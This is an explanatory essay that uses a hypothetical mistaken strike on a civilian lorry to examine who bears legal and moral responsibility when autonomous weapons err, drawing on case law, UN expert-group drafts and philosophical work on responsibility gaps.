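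The court rejected the argument that the case was too political for judges to hear. It relied instead on an American statute that lets people sue the government for negligence but excludes claims arising from the military's "combatant activities" in time of war. The United States had not declared war on Iran, but the court held that the fighting in the Gulf counted as a time of war. It also held that the exclusion applied even if the crew had chosen its target by mistake.

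The court extended the same exclusion to the companies, although the statute protects only the government. It reasoned that during combat the military owes no duty of reasonable care to the people it uses force against. Letting relatives sue a manufacturer for the same shot would restore, through the company, a duty that Congress had removed.

This reasoning would make it very difficult for the driver's family to sue an American developer, even if a design fault caused the strike. The family might argue that the software did not do what the military had ordered. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court set out a separate defence that protects a contractor if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. If the military ordered independent confirmation and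 the developer supplied software that counted copies as confirmation, the developer could not use this defence. American courts have disagreed about how far the wartime exclusion would still protect a contractor then, so the family would have an arguable case but could still lose.

A claim against the commander or the officer in an American court would normally become a claim against the government, which would rely on its immunity. The statute also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. If the family sued at home instead, the attacking state could rely on a 2012 judgment in which the International Court of Justice held that Italy had to respect Germany's immunity for the acts of German armed forces during the Second World War. Immunity is not an obstacle everywhere, since the Dutch case succeeded in Dutch courts against the state that had dropped the bombs.

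#### The settlement with Iran

Iran instead sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989, relying mainly on treaties about civil aviation. The two governments settled in February 1996, before the court had decided whether it had jurisdiction. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians killed, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others. This was part of a $131.8 million settlement that also covered unrelated claims between the two countries.

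The United States did not admit legal liability and called the money *ex gratia*, meaning that it accepted no duty to pay. The families received compensation, but no court decided whether the shooting was unlawful, whether the crew had taken enough precautions or whether the ship's equipment was partly to blame. A court dealing with the lorry would therefore have no ruling on those questions to consult.

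The settlement also required a government willing to pursue the claim for years. Families without that support usually depend on voluntary payments, which can be much smaller. After the Kunduz attack, the US military offered about $6,000 for each person killed, one-fiftieth of the higher rate in the Iranian settlement. The payments were probably smaller more because no state sued than because the mistakes differed legally.

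### Accountability in the expert group's report

According to a United Nations transcript, the chair told states when presenting the September 2026 report that it includes measures on responsibility and accountability. The drafts describe these measures most clearly, and the December 2025 draft had five paragraphs on the subject.

Its first paragraph said that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about autonomous weapons, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". This was to apply throughout a weapon's life cycle, so it would cover the developer as well as the commander. The second required states to ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command. The third recommended understandable displays, clear instructions and training, to promote accountability and reduce the risk of unintended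 attacks. The last two required states to prevent and suppress violations, and to have effective internal ways to investigate, report and act on incidents.

The third paragraph might have helped the lorry driver most, although it was worded only as something states "should" do. If a display had shown that both reports came from the same allied crew, someone could have stopped the strike. The paragraph on investigations would matter most to the family, but an investigation kept inside the military may tell them very little.

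In the group's final week, states generally supported the principle but disagreed about how much to require. Mozambique's delegate said that greater autonomy should not create a gap in responsibility, according to a United Nations transcript. Ukraine objected that the draft asked for accountability for the "means and methods" of warfare rather than for how people use them. It also argued that the duties to suppress and investigate violations reflect customary law and are not purely an internal matter for each state. Peru was willing to drop the word "internal" from the paragraph on investigations, a change that could have left room for outside investigators.

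In a further United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the revision of 3 September instead made the paragraphs on suppressing and investigating violations better reflect states' differing obligations. The chair said the paragraph on investigations kept only what was essential, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". Turkey's reservation that "must" reflects only a state's existing duties also covers any such wording in the adopted text.

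Human Rights Watch says the adopted report also leaves out the draft's references to design and development. This matters for the lorry case, where the most serious mistake was probably in the design. Existing law still applies to the state that bought the software, but the adopted report draws less attention than the draft did to the people who wrote the software.

It also matters that the text no longer includes "traceability". Britain had been willing to rely on "explainability" instead, but in the lorry case the most important fact is where the data came from. The software might correctly list two matching reports as the reason for the attack, and the investigator still wouldn't know that one was a copy of the other.

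The five paragraphs in the December draft did not divide responsibility among a commander, an ally and a developer, which is understandable because 128 states had to accept the text. The general rules on state responsibility, crimes and civil claims therefore govern that question, which is the hardest part of the lorry case.

### Whether existing law is enough

Burak Oktenli argues in the Lieber Institute's article on drone swarms that the law "does not need to be rewritten". States should apply it earlier, when they choose how a group of weapons combines its sensor readings. Before the weapons fly, a legal reviewer should be able to identify where a person exercises judgment in each mode. In the lorry case, a reviewer who asked what counted as confirmation could have found the fault months before the mission.

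Oktenli also cites four difficulties that Vincent Boulanin identified in a 2022 study for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. How the law applies to these weapons is unsettled, some software is unpredictable, responsibility spreads across many people, and commanders may be unable to foresee what a system will do. Oktenli regards only the last as partly an engineering problem. That seems too narrow, because software that records the source of every report would also make responsibility much easier to divide among the commander, the ally and the developer.

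Even a complete, tamper-proof log can contain a false label. In the lorry case, the log might show two matching reports, high confidence and no disagreement. Oktenli therefore wants the record-keeping duty to cover the quality of the data a system receives as well as the decisions it makes.

Elliot Winter is less optimistic, writing in JURIST that the law on who bears responsibility when autonomous weapons kill the wrong person has not caught up. Winter mostly proposes closer human supervision. Stop Killer Robots similarly told the expert group in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that real accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. That claim is too strong for states, which are responsible for the munitions they launch even if nobody supervises them. It is much more convincing for individuals. If an operator looked at the lorry and approved the strike, investigators would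 have a definite decision to examine and a person who could explain it.

The ICRC's proposed rule limiting such weapons to military objectives by nature would not have saved the driver. The munitions were already restricted to air-defence vehicles, and they attacked the lorry because it was wrongly labelled as one. The ICRC's recommendation to use such weapons only where no civilians are present would have prevented the strike by keeping the munitions away from the road.

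Under existing law, it is fairly easy to identify a responsible state but hard to make that state pay compensation or explain what happened. The law rarely punishes individuals for honest mistakes, whether or not a machine was involved, and there are good reasons not to treat every mistake as a war crime. The best case for new law is for narrower rules that set specific duties. States could require that a confirmation come from a separate source, that weapons record where each report originated, and that coalition partners agree who verifies a target. A court could then judge each person's conduct against these duties without first deciding what was "feasible" in a network that nobody fully understood.

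The table assumes honest mistakes throughout and American rules on civil claims.

| | State responsibility | War crime | Command responsibility | Civil claim | Discipline or ordinary criminal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | The attacking state is responsible, probably for failing to verify the target | No, unless the commander knew the lorry was civilian; possible in some national courts for recklessness | No, because no subordinate committed a crime | Becomes a claim against the government, which is immune | Possible for negligence |
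| Officer who set the priorities | The attacking state is responsible | No, for the same reasons | No, for the same reasons | Becomes a claim against the government, which is immune | Possible, especially if the officer never tested the two-report rule |
| Allied sensor crew | The ally may be responsible for its own lack of care | No, unless someone knew that the label was false | No, because no subordinate committed a crime | Probably blocked by the ally's immunity, but depends on its own courts | Possible under the ally's law |
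| Developer | The attacking state is responsible for using the software | No, unless the developer meant to help commit a crime | No, because the developer commands nobody | Probably blocked by *Koohi*; arguable if the software departed from the military's order | Military discipline only if the developer serves in the armed forces; prosecution is unlikely without serious negligence or fraud |

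## Whether responsibility can be lost between people and machines

Even if a court acquitted everyone involved in the lorry strike, the driver's family could still reasonably ask who was to blame. Some philosophers think autonomous weapons may create what they call a *responsibility gap*, where a machine causes a wrong for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

### The responsibility-gap argument

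In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) wrote that someone who operates an ordinary machine according to its manual accepts responsibility for the results, and that the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the manual. Both rules depend on people being able to predict what the machine will do. Matthias argued that they fail for machines that keep learning in use, such as a lift that adapts to a building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. Neither the manufacturer nor the building's owner chose the rule the lift was following.

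Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. Sparrow imagined an aircraft controlled by advanced AI that bombs soldiers who are clearly surrendering, without any fault in its sensors or its orders. The argument can be set out in five premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a death only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
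2. The programmers of a highly autonomous weapon lack both, because it acts partly on what it has learned since they built it.
3. The commander who sends it does not choose its targets, and so lacks control over whom it kills.
4. Nobody can hold the machine itself responsible, because that would require being able to punish it, and a machine cannot suffer.
5. Fighting justly requires that someone can answer for the deaths.
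6. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

In support of the fifth premise, Sparrow wrote that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are owed an answer about who killed them and why. Sparrow accepted that accidents happen in every war, but objected to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to be blamed themselves. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that the adults who arm children are plainly responsible for the killings that follow. This reply is convincing when the commander knows, or should know, that the weapon is unfit, but less so when every test suggested that it was fit.

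The fifth premise is also open to doubt. Matthias noted that society already shares the cost of some accidents it accepts as nobody's fault, such as the loss of a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm. But a state that launches weapons near a road has chosen to endanger people who gain nothing from it, so it owes them more of an explanation than a space agency owes its taxpayers.

The argument barely applies to the lorry case, because a developer wrote the rule that counted a repeated report as a second one; the munitions' software did not learn it. Matthias accepted that programmers can find and fix mistakes in ordinary software and are responsible for them. Sparrow also conceded that a merely unpredictable weapon resembles artillery, where the officer who orders the shot is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. The argument applies much more strongly to a swarm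 whose behaviour emerges from training, because there may be no rule that anyone wrote or could have corrected.

### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

People sometimes use "responsibility gap" for two other problems. One is the problem of *many hands*, which the political scientist Dennis Thompson described in 1980. He wrote about governments in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it, even though each of them controls part of it.

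The *moral crumple zone* is almost the opposite of lost responsibility, because one person gets too much of the blame. Elish (2019) uses the term in *Moral Crumple Zones* for cases in which people blame someone who had only limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The moral version protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator, as EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains in a summary of Elish's work.

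An army worried about responsibility gaps may appoint someone to take the blame and so create a crumple zone. It therefore matters whether a case involves a gap or a crumple zone.

Coordination makes the problem of many hands much worse, because it can create a risk that nobody knowingly took. Suppose the allied crew mislabelled one civilian lorry in 20 as a missile launcher, and a munition's own camera would independently make the same mistake equally often. The officer who required two matching reports would expect the munitions to attack one civilian lorry in 400. Because the software counted the crew's label twice, the real figure was one in 20. If twelve civilian lorries drove through the area, the chance of attacking at least one was 46%, but anyone who trusted the two-report rule would have expected 3%.

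Each of the four could say their own mistake should have been harmless. The crew could expect someone to check its label. The officer had required a check, the commander relied on the officer, and the developer may have assumed that other software would remove duplicates. Each may have been somewhat careless, but their separate faults seem small compared with the driver's death.

Coordination can also make the crumple zone worse if a network keeps a person at the last step but moves the important choices elsewhere. Suppose the commander had given an operator a veto, with five seconds to use it and a screen that read "confirmed by two reports". Investigators would find that someone had watched the munition dive and not stopped it. But the operator would have had no way to discover that both reports came from the same crew. Sparrow raised a similar doubt about pilots who decide to fire based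 on symbols that an AI system has drawn.

Without that operator, the allied crew would be the easiest to blame, since it supplied the false label. It would be fair to blame the crew for a careless label, but not for the software counting it twice.

### Answering for a known risk

Commanders may control more than the responsibility-gap argument implies. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) proposes that a person controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would happen if they gave a certain order and would not happen if they didn't. By this test, the commander controlled whether people in the area were exposed to the risk, but not whether the munitions hit this particular lorry, because slightly different traffic would have led to a different strike or none.

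Himmelreich compares this to a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer does not control which victim dies, but that is no excuse. Because the commander had much better intentions, Himmelreich separates being *answerable* for a decision, which means having to explain it, from being to blame. The head of a mountain rescue team who sends rangers on a dangerous rescue must explain that choice if a ranger dies, but may have done nothing wrong.

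This largely answers Sparrow's claim about the commander, but it does less to resolve the lorry case. Himmelreich expects armed forces to test their weapons and tell commanders how often they fail. In the lorry case, the commander thought the risk was 3% when it was 46%. A commander who never asked how the munitions confirmed a target is at fault for that error. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) considers the most pressing ethical risk of military AI to be this kind of surrender, where commanders use machines as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgment. But if the commander asked and got a wrong answer, more of the blame belongs to whoever gave it.

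Himmelreich also makes the simplifying assumption that no two commanders control the same thing, but in a network they might. Suppose that if the commander had not launched the munitions, the network would have passed the same false label to another unit's missile battery, which would have fired. The driver would then have been in danger whatever either commander alone decided, so Himmelreich's test would not show that either of them controlled the risk. It would be absurd to excuse both, but their responsibility would have to rest on something other than this kind of control. One possibility is that each commander joined an arrangement that they had a duty to check.

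### Setting a tolerable error rate

Simpson and Müller approach the question as engineers might. Builders have to make a bridge to a set standard, an inspector checks it, and drivers have to obey the weight limit. If the bridge collapses under a load it should have carried, at least one of these people is responsible. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, perhaps nobody is, because building every bridge to survive such floods would take money that could do more good elsewhere.

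Public authorities would set a *tolerance level* for how reliably a weapon must attack only combatants. Engineers would have to build the weapon to that level, and commanders could use it only in the conditions for which that level was set. A weapon that met the level might still kill some civilians, and nobody would be to blame for those deaths. Simpson and Müller accept this gap in blame but argue that it does not make the weapon wrong to use.

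The scheme limits what authorities may tolerate. The weapon must put the other side's civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. The munitions that hit the lorry fail the second condition, because the software could easily have recorded where each report came from. Under this scheme, somebody is therefore to blame for the driver's death. It might be the authority, if it set no standard for confirming targets, or the engineers, if they failed to meet one.

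A low average error rate would not be enough either. Simpson and Müller discuss an example from the philosopher James Lenman in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 of them are likely to die.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| Reduce everyone's risk equally | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| Protect 19 million people at the expense of 1 million | 1 in 19 million for most, 1 in 100,000 for the rest | 11 |

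The last policy saves the most lives, but it makes one million people five times as likely to die. Simpson and Müller find it morally objectionable for that reason, unless something else justifies it. Munitions could have the same fault if they hit fewer buses than human crews do but more lorries that look like missile launchers. To detect this, testers would need separate error rates for different kinds of civilian vehicle.

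The driver's family also cannot learn much from a tolerance level alone. Simpson and Müller point out that one patient's hallucinations do not show whether a drug causes them more often than it should. Similarly, one mistaken strike does not show whether a weapon exceeds its permitted error rate. To find out, a state would have to investigate its other strikes, including those that nobody complained about.

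### Assigning responsibility by role

Armed forces can also decide who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) argues that institutions can close responsibility gaps by designing roles with duties attached. In one example, an analyst studies video and decides whether a man is planting a bomb, and an operator fires based on that decision. Each acts because they expect the other to do their part, and both want the man killed only if he is planting a bomb. Miller considers them *jointly responsible*, meaning each is responsible for their own act and, together with the other, for the death.

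This is a good answer to the problem of many hands, because small contributions no longer have to add up to one large one. Miller would even consider holding a whole military unit criminally liable for a very bad result that many members contributed to in small ways, with punishments that could vary by member.

The lorry case is difficult because the four parties were hardly acting together. The allied crew may label hundreds of vehicles a day without knowing which labels will lead to strikes, and the developer may have finished work years earlier. A coalition could bring the crew's role closer to that of Miller's analyst by warning it that the label "launcher" may set off an attack, and by requiring it to report any doubts. The crew would then have a clear duty and a better reason to double-check its labels.

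Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command already solves the problem of lost responsibility, because it lets people attribute a weapon's actions to its creators and to military and civilian superiors. This approach works better within one country's forces than in a coalition, where the sensor crew answers to a different chain of command.

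Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does, in exchange for the prestige of the post. This would guarantee that somebody answers for every death. But agreeing to take the blame does not give the volunteer any control over the machine, so they could become a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for failures they could not prevent. The arrangement would be much fairer if the volunteer also had full access to test results and the power to refuse a launch.

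### Four remedies for the lorry case

The driver's family might want compensation, an explanation or punishment for anyone at fault. Other road users would mainly want to prevent another strike. No single remedy provides all of these.

| Remedy | Prevention | Explanation | Punishment | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named commander | Yes, if the commander can refuse to launch | Why someone took the risk | Possible, if the commander was careless | No |
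| Tamper-evident records | Only of later mistakes | What the machines did, but not whether their data were true | Provides evidence | Provides evidence |
| Legal review of how the group decides | Yes, if the reviewers test the whole network | Who knew about each rule | Easier, if someone ignored a warning | No |
| State liability without fault | Indirectly, through the cost | Very little | No | Yes |

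#### A named commander

Naming a responsible commander before launch gives the family someone who must explain why the mission went ahead. It could also have prevented the strike if the commander had delayed the launch until someone could explain the two-report rule. But naming a commander would not by itself have revealed the fault in the software.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering each military system to the defence ministry as the responsible legal person, and tying the weapons review to the registered version. The ministry would then remain responsible when individual officers retire or change jobs. In the lorry case, registration could also show whether anyone had reviewed the version of the software that counted copies. The proposal would also let armed forces require several designated officers' separate software checks to approve an attack before it goes ahead.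 This would have helped little in the lorry case if all the checks relied on the same false label.

#### Records that nobody can quietly change

A common way to make a log *tamper-evident* is to add to each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. Anyone who changes an old entry then breaks the codes that follow, unless they can recalculate them all. *Hearsay* (2026), which examines the records that AI agents keep, therefore does not count a log as independently checkable if only the system that wrote it has signed it. An outsider needs something else to compare it with, such as a second party's copy. For the munitions, a ground station could keep this copy, receiving each entry during flight. The copy would also help if the munition that hit the lorry destroyed its own log in the strike, although jamming could leave gaps in the copy.

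In a coalition, someone also has to combine the different records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns this job, for AI agents in general, to whoever operates the software that coordinates them. For the lorry, that might be a network office outside both the commander's unit and the allied crew, so the coalition would need to agree before the mission on who will do it.

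Even a perfect log cannot show whether its data were true. Oktenli warns in a Lieber Institute article that an enemy could feed a swarm slightly false data for weeks, and the swarm's records would still be consistent. In the lorry case, investigators would need evidence from outside the network, such as photographs of the wreck or the driver's delivery papers, to establish that the vehicle was civilian.

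#### Review of how the group reaches decisions

Oktenli wants legal reviewers to examine how a swarm combines its members' readings, whether by separate thresholds, a lead drone or success as a group. In the lorry case, testers could have found the fault by sending one false report into the network, having a munition relay it, and checking whether the others counted it as two reports. Testing each munition alone would have missed the fault, which appeared only when the munitions exchanged reports. Engineers would need to repeat the test after each software update and whenever a new ally joined the network.

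Such a review can also make it fairer to blame people. If the test had revealed the fault and the officer had used the two-report rule anyway, the officer would have known the real risk. The responsibility-gap argument relies on people lacking foresight, but someone could have obtained much of that knowledge before launch. A state should not be able to avoid blame by choosing not to look, so skipping an obvious test should itself be grounds for blame.

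#### Liability without fault

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed *war torts* in 2016. A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation. Crootof argued that states should be strictly liable for serious violations of the law of war that their autonomous weapons cause, so they would have to pay even if nobody had been careless or meant harm. Her proposal is modeled on the law on dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives, where a company pays for the damage however careful it was.

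The driver's family would no longer have to find out which of the four parties was at fault. But the state might still avoid paying under the 2016 proposal if the law treats an honest mistake as no violation. In 2022 Crootof proposed a broader version, in which states would also pay for civilian harm from lawful attacks. Either version would need a court or claims commission that could hear the case despite state immunity.

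Even when nobody is to blame for a harm, someone may still owe compensation for it. Simpson and Müller think a drug company may owe compensation for a rare side effect even if it was right to sell the drug. Similarly, a state that benefits from using risky weapons should not leave a lorry driver's family to bear the cost.

How much harm this would prevent depends on the size of the payments. Suppose fixing the software would cost $1 million and save ten civilian lives over the weapon's service life. At $300,000 per death, the higher rate in the Iran Air settlement, the fix would save the state $3 million in compensation. At the $6,000 per death the US military offered after the Kunduz hospital attack, it would save only $60,000, and a state that cared only about money would leave the fault in place.

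Liability without fault could also make an explanation of a strike less likely, because a state that has to pay anyway has less reason to allow an investigation. A claims commission could reduce this danger by requiring the state to hand over its records and give the family a written account of the strike before the commission closes the claim.
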